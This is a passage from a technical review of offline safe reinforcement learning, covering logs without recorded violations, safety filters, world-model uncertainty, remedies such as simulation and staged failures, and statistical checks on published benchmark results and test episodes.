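| Plain imitation | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 |
| CAPS | 0.38 | 4.96 | 1 |
| LSPC | 0.38 | 6.99 | 2 |
| CDT | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 |
| CCAC | 0.08 | 12.55 | 3 |

Even plain imitation averaged about 44 violations per episode, although the data it imitated contained none. Small imitation errors presumably led it into hazards that the logged behavior had narrowly avoided. FISOR averaged about 107 violations per episode and earned a higher return, as one would expect of a policy that optimizes reward without having learned which states are unsafe.

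Nine of these tasks also appear in the original FISOR results. On those nine, removing the unsafe data raised FISOR's average return from 0.30 to 0.60 and its normalized cost from 0.35 to 12.6. The two papers used slightly different training settings, but these are unlikely to explain such a large change.

Restoring a tenth of the unsafe data helped only partly. FISOR's average cost was between 6.75 and 7.05 in each of three random draws of this tenth. The effect differed greatly between kinds of task. On the 12 navigation tasks, the cost fell from 11.8 to 8.7. On the five tasks with a speed limit, it fell from 8.0 to 2.5, and on HalfCheetah from 16.13 to almost zero. A plausible reason is that a speed limit is a threshold on one quantity, so a few violations are enough to locate it, whereas a robot can run into a hazard from many directions and in many layouts.

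These results differ sharply from Zheng and colleagues' own test, in which FISOR still met the limits with a tenth of the log. They removed safe and unsafe records together, which preserves the violation rate for each kind of action, whereas removing only unsafe records lowers it, as in the overtaking example. This explanation is tentative because the tests used different tasks, but a large log clearly doesn't make up for having too few violations.

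Two smaller studies test methods that learn mainly by imitation. *OSIL* (2026) learns from a general log plus examples of trajectories to avoid. On one navigation task, its performance declined gradually as the number of these examples fell from 50 to 5. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) trains a policy to resemble desirable trajectories and avoid undesirable ones. On three tasks, training on only the desirable ones gave high returns at fairly low cost. Training on only the undesirable ones usually gave very low returns, and on AntCircle it also gave very high cost. Imitating good trajectories thus seems to depend less on recorded violations than learning a safety value does, although plain imitation failed on all 17 tasks in the larger test.

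Tabbara and Sibai tried an extremely cautious way to make up for missing information when learning barrier functions. They sampled random actions in every safe logged state, predicted the next states and labeled all of them unsafe. Averaged over five controllers, the resulting filter raised the normalized cost from 1.49 to 6.92 on Swimmer and from 0.74 to 1.02 on Hopper. A larger network did not solve the problem, with costs of 6.63 on Swimmer and 1.90 on Hopper. As with the in-distribution barrier, many nearby states get contradictory labels.

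Researchers who can choose their data often collect failures on purpose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery* (2023) trains its safety value on two million transitions, half of them from random actions, and keeps only the last 100 transitions before each violation. Collecting failures on purpose is easy in a simulator, but a hospital or a car manufacturer cannot do it.

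### Symptoms a designer can check before deployment

The simplest check is to count the violations in the log for each kind of hazard, along with the recordings that ended in an intervention. If the log contains no violations for one kind of hazard, the network's outputs about that hazard are not based on any observed harm.

Next, the designer can plot V_h over the logged states. If the log contains no violations, V_h is almost constant at −1. FISOR's rule of choosing M so that the average V_h is near zero then cannot work, because no record has the label M and the average stays at −1 whatever M is. In MoViL, the corresponding sign is that the share of validation states passing each layer never falls. Tabbara and Sibai found that the in-distribution barrier function could also assign the same value to every state if its threshold for unusual actions was badly chosen.

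With a graded h, the number of records with V_h near zero shows how well the log covers the boundary. In the log of drivers who stopped at least 10 m from the wall, no record would have an exact V_h above −10. The count is less informative when h is labeled only −1 or 25, because exact values then jump from −1 to well above zero wherever a violation is both close and unavoidable. With these labels, it is more useful to look for pairs of similar states whose values have clearly opposite signs.

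A filter can be tested on logged states without moving the car. If the log comes from careful drivers, the filter should pass most of their actions, so the designer should also test it on reckless ones, such as coasting at 10 m/s in every state. If the filter never intervenes, it has probably learned nothing about the danger, provided that coasting is dangerous in some of the logged states. If it isn't dangerous in any of them, the designer can make up states closer to the wall, but passing the test there shows only that the network extrapolates sensibly.

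Another check is to train several safety networks from different random starting weights. If the sign of Q_h differs between networks near the estimated boundary, the data there are probably too thin to determine it. Matching signs are weaker evidence that the data are sufficient, because networks trained on a log with no recorded violations will all predict −1.

Missing rescue actions are easier to detect because the designer usually knows what the actuators can do. For the car, the designer can plot the hardest logged braking at each speed and distance. If that braking never exceeds 1 m/s² but the brakes can deliver 2 m/s², the learned region is probably too small, and the data contain no example of the braking the policy would need in an emergency.

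## Supplying what the logged data lacks

Better training cannot fill these gaps, so the designer has to get the missing information elsewhere. If the data lacks violations, the designer needs to know what the rule forbids, and if the data lacks rescue actions, what the system can do in an emergency. Most remedies supply only one of these.

### Writing the violation function by hand

If people can state the rule, the simplest remedy is to write it as a formula for h and relabel every transition. For the drivers who always stopped at least 10 m from the wall, a rule against coming within 9 m gives h = 9 − d, where d is the distance to the wall. The relabeled log still has no violations, but a stop at 10 m now has h = −1 and a stop at 20 m has h = −11, so the network can learn that danger increases toward the wall.

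This assumes that the designer has thought of every hazard and that each one can be detected from the recorded features. A formula for the distance to a wall cannot detect a collision with a cyclist. In the walking-robot task described earlier, some violations could not be detected from the recorded speeds.

A formula for h also leaves the dynamics unknown. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) placed the same circular obstacle in front of two simulated vehicles that differed only in how strongly they could turn and change speed. The less agile vehicle had a larger set of states from which a collision was unavoidable, although h was the same for both. With h = 9 − d, the car needs a distance of 34 m to stay safe at 10 m/s, but a learner that has seen only gentle braking will require 59 m.

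### Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe

Some rules, such as "do not spill" or "do not topple the tower", are hard to write as formulas. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced the latent safety filter for such rules in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). It uses a *world model*, a set of networks that compress camera images into a vector, the latent state, and predict how actions change it. A classifier trained on labeled images supplies h. A reinforcement learning algorithm then uses the discounted safety recursion to learn a safety value and a fallback policy from experience simulated in the world model. At runtime, the filter predicts the result of each proposed action and switches to the fallback if the safety value leaves too little margin.

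*AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify the forbidden condition at runtime with an image. This makes the condition easier to change, but its safety filter still depends on the world model's predictions.

Those predictions can be badly wrong where data are missing. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) trains a world model on data from a simulated car that never entered one of two forbidden regions. When the imagined car drives into that region, the model predicts an abrupt jump to a safe place elsewhere. A filter trained on such predictions classifies entering the region as safe.

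Their method, UNISafe, counts unreliable predictions as failures:

1. Train five or ten additional networks to predict the next latent state, each with its own estimate of the noise.
2. Measure their disagreement u on each imagined transition. It is near zero if all the networks predict the same broad range of outcomes, and large if each confidently predicts a different one.
3. Set a threshold ε using held-out trajectories.
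4. Replace h with max{h, κ(u − ε)}, where κ is a positive constant, and learn the safety value as before.

Because the new h enters the reachability computation, the filter also avoids states from which it could no longer avoid an unfamiliar transition.

For the car, Seo and colleagues set ε with 500 held-out trajectories. They found the 95th percentile of the disagreement values in each trajectory, then chose ε so that 95 percent of these percentiles fall at or below it. A new trajectory from the same source therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of having no more than 5 percent of its transitions exceed ε. This limits false alarms on familiar behavior but does not bound missed dangers, because the calibration data contain no examples of them.

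Seo and colleagues tested the filter with a log of 1,000 trajectories, none of which entered the forbidden region. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states, was 94 percent. When they raised ε by 0.3, the filter detected only 43 percent of the unsafe states.

They also tested the filter on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three:

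| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and unfamiliar transitions | 20% | 8% | 38% |

UNISafe was tested on a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 action sequences that had previously brought the tower down. The tower collapsed in 82 percent of the replays with the filter for known failures and in 8 percent with UNISafe. The log for this task included 90 failures, so the result does not show that UNISafe works without logged failures.

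However, this approach confines the system to what the log demonstrates. In another car test, Seo and colleagues had to switch off the penalty outside the mapped area, because otherwise the filter would have penalized the car for successfully driving away from the obstacle. If the braking car's log has no braking above 1 m/s² and no positions within 10 m of the wall, this approach requires the car to be at least 60 m from the wall at 10 m/s. It also discourages hard braking in an emergency, as do the barrier methods that label unlikely actions as unsafe.

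### Confident errors in the world model

Disagreement between networks is only a proxy for error, because networks trained on the same log can agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch that made a simulated car travel 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The disagreement between UNISafe's networks stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

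Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in the type of world model that UNISafe uses, which they describe in *Biased Dreams*. Imagined trajectories that start in unfamiliar states tend to drift back toward familiar ones, so the disagreement falls even as the prediction becomes less accurate. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) addresses this by attaching a learned uncertainty estimate to every predicted state and accumulating these estimates along the trajectory.

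Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with the next observation. When recent errors are large, their filter considers a wider range of possible latent states and uses the worst safety value among them. When camera images were delayed in a real task with a tomato in a dustpan, the filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best alternative. But it can react only after an error appears, which may be too late at the edge of the feasible region. UNISafe had the fewest failures in a simulated manipulation task with changed timing or delayed images, but it often stalled the robot.

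The latent state may also omit the hazard. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, rolled a simulated ball through a maze containing a block. They compared 600 pairs of scenes in which the same push was dangerous in one and safe in the other, depending only on where the block was. The camera images showed the block, but the world model's latent state did not preserve it, so the filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair.

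This filter, calibrated to accept about 2 percent of hazardous actions, refused 30 percent of the safe ones, and the ball reached only 39 percent of its reachable goals. A separate encoder trained on safety labels reduced the refusals to 16 percent, and the ball then reached 72 percent of the goals, as many as without a filter. Training that encoder requires labeled hazards, which a log without violations does not contain.

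### Generating transitions with physics or a simulator

A simulator can supply both violations and rescue actions. Mootz and colleagues made their labels by applying random pushes to the ball and then simulating a brake. They marked a push as hazardous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the push or the braking, as happened in about 17 percent of the transitions. A designer could also start a simulator from logged states, brake harder than the logged actions did, and add the results to the log. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same use in autonomous driving, where developers simulate collisions and sudden braking because the real events are too rare or dangerous to record.

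These labels depend on the backup maneuver. If a car could avoid an obstacle by swerving but not by braking, a simulation in which it only brakes will label the state infeasible. This makes the learned feasible region too small, which is safer than making it too large.

An inaccurate simulator can make the region too large. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a wall 30 m away, and its brakes decelerate it at 2 m/s² in the simulator but only 1.6 m/s² in reality. The simulated car stops in time, but the real one hits the wall at 2 m/s. The designer can require safety under every error within a known bound, as Lindemann and colleagues do for barrier functions.

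Ma, Kantaros and colleagues estimate such a bound from data in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026). They learn a dynamics model, measure its errors on held-out transitions and choose an interval wide enough to cover, say, 95 percent of them. They carry the intervals forward step by step and check whether every state in the resulting ranges obeys the rule. In seven simulated settings, their policies had stronger provable guarantees than the alternatives and still earned high rewards. The guarantee is probabilistic and covers a limited number of steps. It also requires the held-out data to resemble the data the policy encounters in use. For example, errors measured during gentle braking do not bound the error during hard braking.

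### Staging failures on purpose

Where failures are cheap, a designer can simply cause some. Seo and colleagues measured the benefit by adding random trajectories, some of which hit an obstacle, to 1,000 expert trajectories that always avoided it:

| Random trajectories added | Share of recorded states in violation | Balanced accuracy, known failures only | Balanced accuracy, UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
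| 0 | 0% | 50% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 79% | 93% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 84% | 93% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 75% | 92% |
| 500 | 6.7% | 97% | 97% |

Without failures in the data, the ordinary filter did no better than chance. Adding ten random trajectories helped a lot, and adding 500 made the uncertainty penalty unnecessary. Results dipped at 100, however, so small additions do not help reliably. The car has only three state variables, so a robot in a cluttered room would probably need many more failures.

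The most informative tests start close to the suspected boundary and use the best available rescue action. A crash after coasting at 10 m/s from 30 m does little to locate the boundary, because the car could have stopped by braking. If full braking at that speed fails from 24 m and succeeds from 26 m, the boundary lies between the two distances. If the designer knows only that it lies between 20 and 30 m, each test at the midpoint halves the range. Five tests narrow it to about 0.3 m, provided the outcomes are repeatable. The designer needs to repeat the series at other speeds.

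Separate tests can supply the violations and the rescue actions. Braking fully on an empty track shows the car's stopping distance without risking a crash. If the rule itself has to be learned from examples, testers can drive the car into a foam wall to record collisions.

### Inferring the rule from what experts avoided

Careful experts gave up reward to obey the rule, so their logged choices are indirect evidence of it. *Inverse constraint learning* tries to recover the rule from those choices. In an early version, *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), Chou, Berenson and Ozay divide the space into cells and look for trajectories that would have served the expert's goal better. Every cell on a demonstrated trajectory must be safe, and each better trajectory must contain at least one unsafe cell. If a better trajectory crosses cells 3, 4 and 5, and demonstrations cross 3 and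 5, then cell 4 must be unsafe.

Newer methods train a policy to maximize the expert's reward, then train a classifier to distinguish its states from the expert's. With ideal training, Qadri and colleagues show that the classifier's score is

log(how often the learner visits s / how often the expert visits s).

The score is infinite at states that the learner visits and the expert never does. Experts avoid both the forbidden states and those from which a violation is unavoidable. Qadri and colleagues prove that the method therefore recovers the whole infeasible region if the experts visit every feasible state with positive probability. In their experiment with about 200 demonstration tasks, the learned regions approximated the correct ones, and the researchers attribute the errors to limited coverage.

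A vehicle's safety filter can directly use the infeasible region learned for that vehicle. The region does not transfer well to a vehicle with better brakes, because it includes states from which only the original vehicle would crash.

An expert's avoidance of a state is evidence of a constraint only if the expert had a reason to enter that state and was able to. Suppose the learner's assumed reward is higher the closer drivers stop to a wall. If they all stop 10 m away, the learner infers that the last 10 m are forbidden. But the drivers may only want room to turn around, which the assumed reward leaves out.

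Varying the incentives helps to show whether drivers keep a 10 m gap because of a preference or a rule. If drivers in a hurry stop at 4 m, the gap was a preference that being in a hurry can outweigh. A rule is more likely if everyone stops at 10 m whatever the reward for going closer, although a strong preference would produce the same behavior. Asking the drivers is usually easier when the designer can interview them.

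### Continuing with limited online interaction

Zheng and colleagues propose extending FISOR with safe online learning, in which the policy gathers data in the states it reaches. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the policy must meet online safety requirements from the moment it starts collecting data.

*Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024) found that starting an ordinary online algorithm from networks trained offline often leads to poor performance and sometimes to complete training failure. Several methods therefore keep a fallback. *Failure-Aware RL* (2026), which trains real robots to manipulate objects, switches to a recovery policy when the predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

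Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, guarantee safety during learning, but only in the sense that expected cost stays within a budget. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy learned from a log or simulator. Before each new action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost if the cautious policy takes over afterwards. If the sum is below the budget, SOOPER takes the new action; otherwise, the cautious policy acts. The guarantee holds with high probability, assuming that the cautious policy is safe, the dynamics are smooth and the model's error estimates are reliable.

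Under a zero-violation rule, d is 0. Since costs are never negative, the sum can never be below d, so SOOPER always follows the cautious policy and explores nothing new. Exploring with this method therefore requires dropping the hard constraint during data collection.

Experimental results can be better than the guarantee. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from a log that may contain unsafe behavior and met its safety constraint in every training episode across 25 runs. However, a fallback triggered by predicted cost may never activate if the log contains no violations and nobody supplies the safety rule.

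Online interaction is best suited to finding rescue actions. Suppose the car is 69 m from the wall at 10 m/s, and the controller tries full braking for one second. Even if this has no effect, the car will still be 59 m from the wall, which leaves enough room to stop outside the 9 m zone by braking at the familiar 1 m/s². The test is safe as long as hard braking cannot make things worse, for example by causing a skid. Cautious exploration is much less useful for finding missing violations, since it is designed to avoid them.

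### Choosing a remedy for each gap

The table lists the remedies for each gap in the order a designer should usually consider them.

| Missing from the log | Remedy | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | Write h by hand | A rule people can state and features that reveal it |
| Violations | Stage or simulate failures | Harmless failures or an accurate simulator |
| Violations | Infer the rule from experts | Known goals that would draw experts toward the hazard |
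| Rescue actions | Test the actuators away from the hazard | Enough free space |
| Rescue actions | Simulate them | A reliable bound on the simulator's error |
| Rescue actions | Explore cautiously online | A tested fallback and some tolerance for risk |
| Either, if nothing else works | Treat unfamiliar states as unsafe | Willingness to stay within demonstrated behavior |

Suppose the car's log has both gaps, with no braking above 1 m/s² and no stops closer than 10 m, and people walk within 9 m of the wall. The designer sets h = 9 − d and measures full braking on an empty track. If the results range from 1.8 to 2.1 m/s², a simulator set to the lowest value, 1.8 m/s², can generate the missing transitions near the boundary. These transitions also give the policy examples of hard braking to imitate.

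At 10 m/s, the car now needs 36.8 m, down from 59 m with the hand-written rule alone. The start at 30 m is still infeasible at that speed, and the car must be travelling at no more than 8.7 m/s when it gets there. The tests should also cover the surfaces the car will drive on. If the brakes deliver only 1.2 m/s² on a wet road, the required distance at 10 m/s rises to 50.7 m.

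## Checking how safe a learned policy is

After training, the designer has to find out how often the policy still breaks the rule. Published benchmark scores are average costs, so they are less useful for this than they seem.

### What a passing score allows

DSRL evaluates policies against a limit on average episode cost. This is a cost budget, the softer rule that methods aiming for zero violations were meant to replace. Keswani and colleagues use this standard criterion to compare their results with earlier methods, but acknowledge that it does not measure whether every state satisfies the constraint.

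FISOR, for example, passes on CarPush2 with an average cost of about 9 per episode. Even a policy that scores 0.00 may have some violations, because Zheng and colleagues average over 60 episodes (20 for each of three training runs) and round to two decimals. One violating step in 60 episodes gives an average cost of 0.017, which becomes 0.003 when divided by a limit of 5 and appears in the table as 0.00.

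Averaging over training runs can also hide an unsafe policy. Keswani and colleagues report a normalized cost for FISOR on CarGoal1 of 0.83, where the limit is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.57 across three runs. If all three runs had met the limit, the standard deviation could have been at most 0.29, so at least one run exceeded it. The paper's own method, FOCAL, has a cost of 0.65 on CarGoal2 with a standard deviation of 1.10. Because costs cannot be negative, one run must have had a cost of about 1.9 and the other two must have been close to zero. The policy from that one run averaged a cost of about 19 per episode, almost twice the limit, although FOCAL is listed as safe on this task in the table. By the same reasoning, at least one run exceeded the limit on two tasks for FISOR and five for FOCAL.

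### The same method in two papers

Scores for the same method can differ greatly between papers. The table shows two sets of published FISOR results as raw cost per episode, calculated by multiplying each normalized cost by that paper's cost limit. Zheng and colleagues used a limit of 5 on these tasks, and Wang and Zhang state a limit of 10.

| Task | Return, Zheng and colleagues | Cost, Zheng and colleagues | Return, Wang and Zhang | Cost, Wang and Zhang |
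|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive, easy-dense | 0.36 | 1.25 | 0.52 | 12.6 |
| MetaDrive, easy-mean | 0.38 | 1.25 | 0.43 | 6.7 |
| MetaDrive, medium-sparse | 0.42 | 1.1 | 0.43 | 0.8 |
| AntRun | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 7.6 |
| CarRun | 0.73 | 0.7 | 0.80 | 0.0 |

The second paper's cost is ten times the first's on easy-dense and, at the same return, about 50 times the first's on AntRun. Its cost is lower than the first's on medium-sparse and CarRun.

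The different limits should not matter, because FISOR does not use a cost limit in training. Both papers use DSRL data and evaluate three training runs on 20 episodes each. Chance differences between runs are an unlikely explanation for easy-dense, where the standard deviation in the table of Keswani and colleagues is equivalent to a raw cost of only 0.75. (Their FISOR averages match the original ones on every shared task, so they are probably the same results and not a replication.)

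Part of the difference may come from mixed-up cost limits. Five of Wang and Zhang's entries for another method, CPQ, have exactly the same return and normalized cost as those of Zheng and colleagues, even though the stated limits differ by a factor of two. One of these entries, for BallRun, has a normalized cost of 13.67. With a limit of 10, this would be a cost of 137 in a 100-step episode, which is impossible if each step costs at most 1, while a limit of 5 would give 68. Wang and Zhang therefore seem to have copied at least these five entries without converting them.

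If the FISOR entries also used a limit of 5, the cost on easy-dense would be 6.3, still five times the original. Software differences could explain the rest of the gap. For example, Zheng and colleagues keep the MetaDrive version of FISOR in a separate branch of their code, and someone could run the wrong branch. But that would not explain the gap on AntRun, which uses the main branch, so the cause remains unknown.

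*Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* provides a third set of results. Like the original results, these show FISOR's cost close to zero on three circling tasks, but the return is 0.25 on CarCircle, compared with 0.40 in the original, and 0.62 on DroneCircle, compared with 0.48. A designer choosing between methods should rerun them under identical conditions and compare raw costs.

### How much a clean test proves

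Suppose a policy violates the rule in a share p of episodes. The chance that n independent test episodes are all free of violations is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest p that a clean test leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence, which is roughly 3/n:

| Test episodes, all without violations | Highest plausible share of violating episodes |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
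| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A policy that fails once in 21 episodes can therefore get through the usual 60 episodes without a failure. Those episodes are also split among three separately trained policies, so each policy is tested on only 20. Three training runs without failures are even weaker evidence that the training procedure is safe. Even if 63 percent of training runs produced an unsafe policy, three runs in a row would all produce safe ones 5 percent of the time. The designer should therefore test the policy that will be deployed.

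Tayal and colleagues tested their policy from 500 starting states per task and found no violations on the boat navigation task. This result supports a failure rate below about 0.6 percent for similar starting states. If two episodes had failed, the upper bound would be 1.3 percent.

A policy with a safe rate close to 100 percent can still fail often. The best safe rate in *V-OCBF*'s Dubins car test was 98.28 percent, so about one episode in 58 failed. At that rate, a system that runs 100 episodes a day has an 82 percent chance of at least one violation on the first day.

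Episode length also matters. A policy that completes 500 one-minute drives without a violation has driven for about eight hours, and it could still violate the rule once every three hours on average. Showing a failure rate below one in a million episodes would take about three million episodes without a violation. For requirements this strict, developers have to combine testing with a proof or a physical safeguard, such as a separate emergency brake.

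### A more informative test

Before the test, the designer should freeze the policy, the safety threshold and any filter, and decide how many episodes to run. For each episode, the designer should record whether a violation occurred, how many steps broke the rule and the highest value of h. The designer can then report the share of violation-free episodes with its confidence bound, along with the worst episode. If h is graded, it also shows near misses, such as a car that stops 5 cm from the wall.

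Ordinary starting states may rarely test the policy where it is weakest. Suppose 1 percent of starts are close to the edge of the feasible region, and the policy fails from half of those and from no others. Its overall failure rate is 0.5 percent, and 500 ordinary episodes have an 8 percent chance of showing no failure. If the designer instead runs 100 episodes from starts near the edge, about 50 will fail. The designer should report the near-edge results separately, because they do not estimate the failure rate in normal use.

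In traffic, the difficulty of a test also depends on what other drivers do. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) generates difficult tests in the CARLA driving simulator. It first learns the tested car's feasible region with FISOR's training losses, from trajectories recorded with several driving algorithms. It then trains other vehicles to interfere with the car, but rewards interference only while the car stays in that region. This produced more near misses than ordinary simulated traffic, and far fewer unavoidable collisions than training the other vehicles without this restriction.

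If the learned region wrongly includes a state from which no driver could avoid a crash, such a test counts the crash as a failure of the policy. The region may also wrongly exclude a state, and then the other vehicles avoid creating a situation that the policy should be able to handle. The designer can check whether some states are labeled correctly by trying the best known evasive maneuver from them.

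The test should also include disturbances. Suppose a car is moving at 10 m/s and the policy starts to brake 25 m from the wall, which is just enough distance to stop at the expected 2 m/s². If the brakes deliver only 1.6 m/s², the car hits the wall at 4.5 m/s. If the brakes work fully but start 0.1 seconds late, the car travels an extra meter before braking and hits the wall at 2 m/s. The designer can increase one such error at a time until the policy fails and report the largest error it tolerates. The error should be constant during each run, because random noise partly cancels out.

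To test the learned region itself, the designer can apply the method to a small system with known dynamics and compare the result with a grid solution, as Wang and Zhang do for the Dubins car. The comparison needs two rates:

- The false-safe rate is the share of truly unsafe states that the method accepts.
- The false-unsafe rate is the share of truly safe states that it rejects.

Overall accuracy can hide the more dangerous error, which is accepting unsafe states. If 5 percent of states are unsafe, a method that accepts every state is 95 percent accurate but has a false-safe rate of 100 percent. Disagreements within about one grid cell of the boundary are inconclusive, because the grid solution is only approximate there. Good rates on a small system show that the method can work, but they do not establish what the rates would be on a robot with more state variables and a different log.

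### Calibrating the safety threshold

Even in an accurate feasible region, the trained policy may fail where a safer one would succeed. In Safe Flow Q-Learning, Tayal and colleagues therefore tighten the condition V_h ≤ 0 to V_h ≤ δ, where δ is zero or negative. They choose δ with *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that uses errors on a calibration sample to bound the error rate on new cases. In outline, the procedure is:

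1. Draw starting states at random from those with V_h ≤ 0.
2. Run the finished policy from each state and record which runs violate the rule.
3. For each candidate threshold δ, count the n sampled states with V_h ≤ δ and the k failures among them.
4. Choose the loosest threshold at which these counts support the desired failure rate ε with confidence 1 − β.

The counts are good enough if

Σ from i = 0 to k of C(n, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(n−i) ≤ β,

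where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n runs. The left side is the probability of seeing at most k failures if the true failure rate is ε. With no failures, it reduces to (1 − ε)^n, the formula used above for clean tests. (The published theorem defines the error rate in a way that ends the sum one term too early, so a clean sample would seem to prove a failure rate of zero. The definition in its proof gives the correct sum.)

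Suppose the designer wants at most 1 percent failures with 95 percent confidence. Six of 500 sampled starts fail, which gives an upper bound of 2.4 percent. Five of the six failures have V_h between −0.05 and 0. Setting δ = −0.05 leaves 480 starts, of which one fails, so the bound drops to 0.98 percent. The designer can then accept starts with V_h ≤ −0.05, but this rejects 4 percent of the starts accepted before.

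This calculation is slightly optimistic because the formula applies to a threshold fixed in advance, and the designer chose this one after seeing where the failures were. Testing the threshold on a fresh sample solves the problem. For instance, at most one failure in 473 new starts would confirm the 1 percent limit.

Tayal and colleagues obtained δ = −0.07 for Hopper, where the speed limit is 0.74, and −0.04 for Walker2D. δ remained zero for the boat and the other three robots. The threshold δ changes which starting states count as safe, but it does not change the policy's actions. The guarantee is an average over those states, so the remaining failures may all occur in one kind of situation.

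The method assumes that the calibration cases and future cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds if both are drawn independently from the same distribution. The assumption fails if the calibration starts were on dry roads and the car later drives on wet ones. It also fails if the designer retrains the policy, because the recorded outcomes came from the old policy. Using δ as a new limit on the policy's actions also changes the policy, so it requires another calibration. Successive states in one episode are not independent, so a 1,000-step episode counts as one case.

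For the same reason, the original log cannot provide the calibration outcomes. It records what happened under the behavior policy, but step 2 requires outcomes under the new policy. The designer has to run the new policy in a simulator, which adds the simulator's errors, or on the real system, where some test runs may cause harm. Supporting the 1 percent limit takes at least 299 runs, and a sample of 299 must contain no violations.

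### Evidence from physical systems

The FISOR project page of Zheng and colleagues lists three practical applications: generating safety-critical scenarios, cooling data centers and avoiding collisions. *FREA* fits the first, but Chen and colleagues ran it only in simulation and used the learned region to control the surrounding traffic.

The strongest evidence from a real system comes from data center cooling. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on historical data and let it operate the air-cooling units of a commercial data center. In about 2,000 hours of experiments, including a 14-day run with four cooling units, it used 14 to 21 percent less cooling energy than the conventional controller and violated no safety or operating constraints. For some comparisons, the conventional controller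 ran in May and the new one around the end of June, but the periods compared had similar server loads.

However, the controller in the commercial data center used a different offline method from FISOR, based on a neural network designed to respect the physics of the server room. FISOR was one of several comparison methods on a smaller physical testbed with 22 servers and one air conditioner. Zhan and colleagues report that, on this testbed, their controller never exceeded the temperature limit and saved the most energy among the methods that kept temperatures safe. The project shows that offline reinforcement learning can run a real industrial system, but it is not evidence that learned feasible regions are reliable.

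If violations occur at random at a constant rate, the 2,000-hour record also can't rule out an average of one about every 670 hours, or four weeks. A server room usually warms up slowly enough for staff or a backup controller to step in, but in a car there may be less than a second to do so.

The closest work on collision avoidance is by Jiang and colleagues, who learned their safety value from data from a real car but tested the driving policies only in simulation.

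Two smaller experiments did test learned safety methods on physical robots, but neither came close to demonstrating zero violations. Yu, Farrell and colleagues' wheeled robot moved among pedestrians and succeeded in 28 of 30 runs, so its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 20 percent. With Seo and colleagues' filter, the Jenga tower fell in four of 50 replays, so the true rate could be as high as 17 percent.
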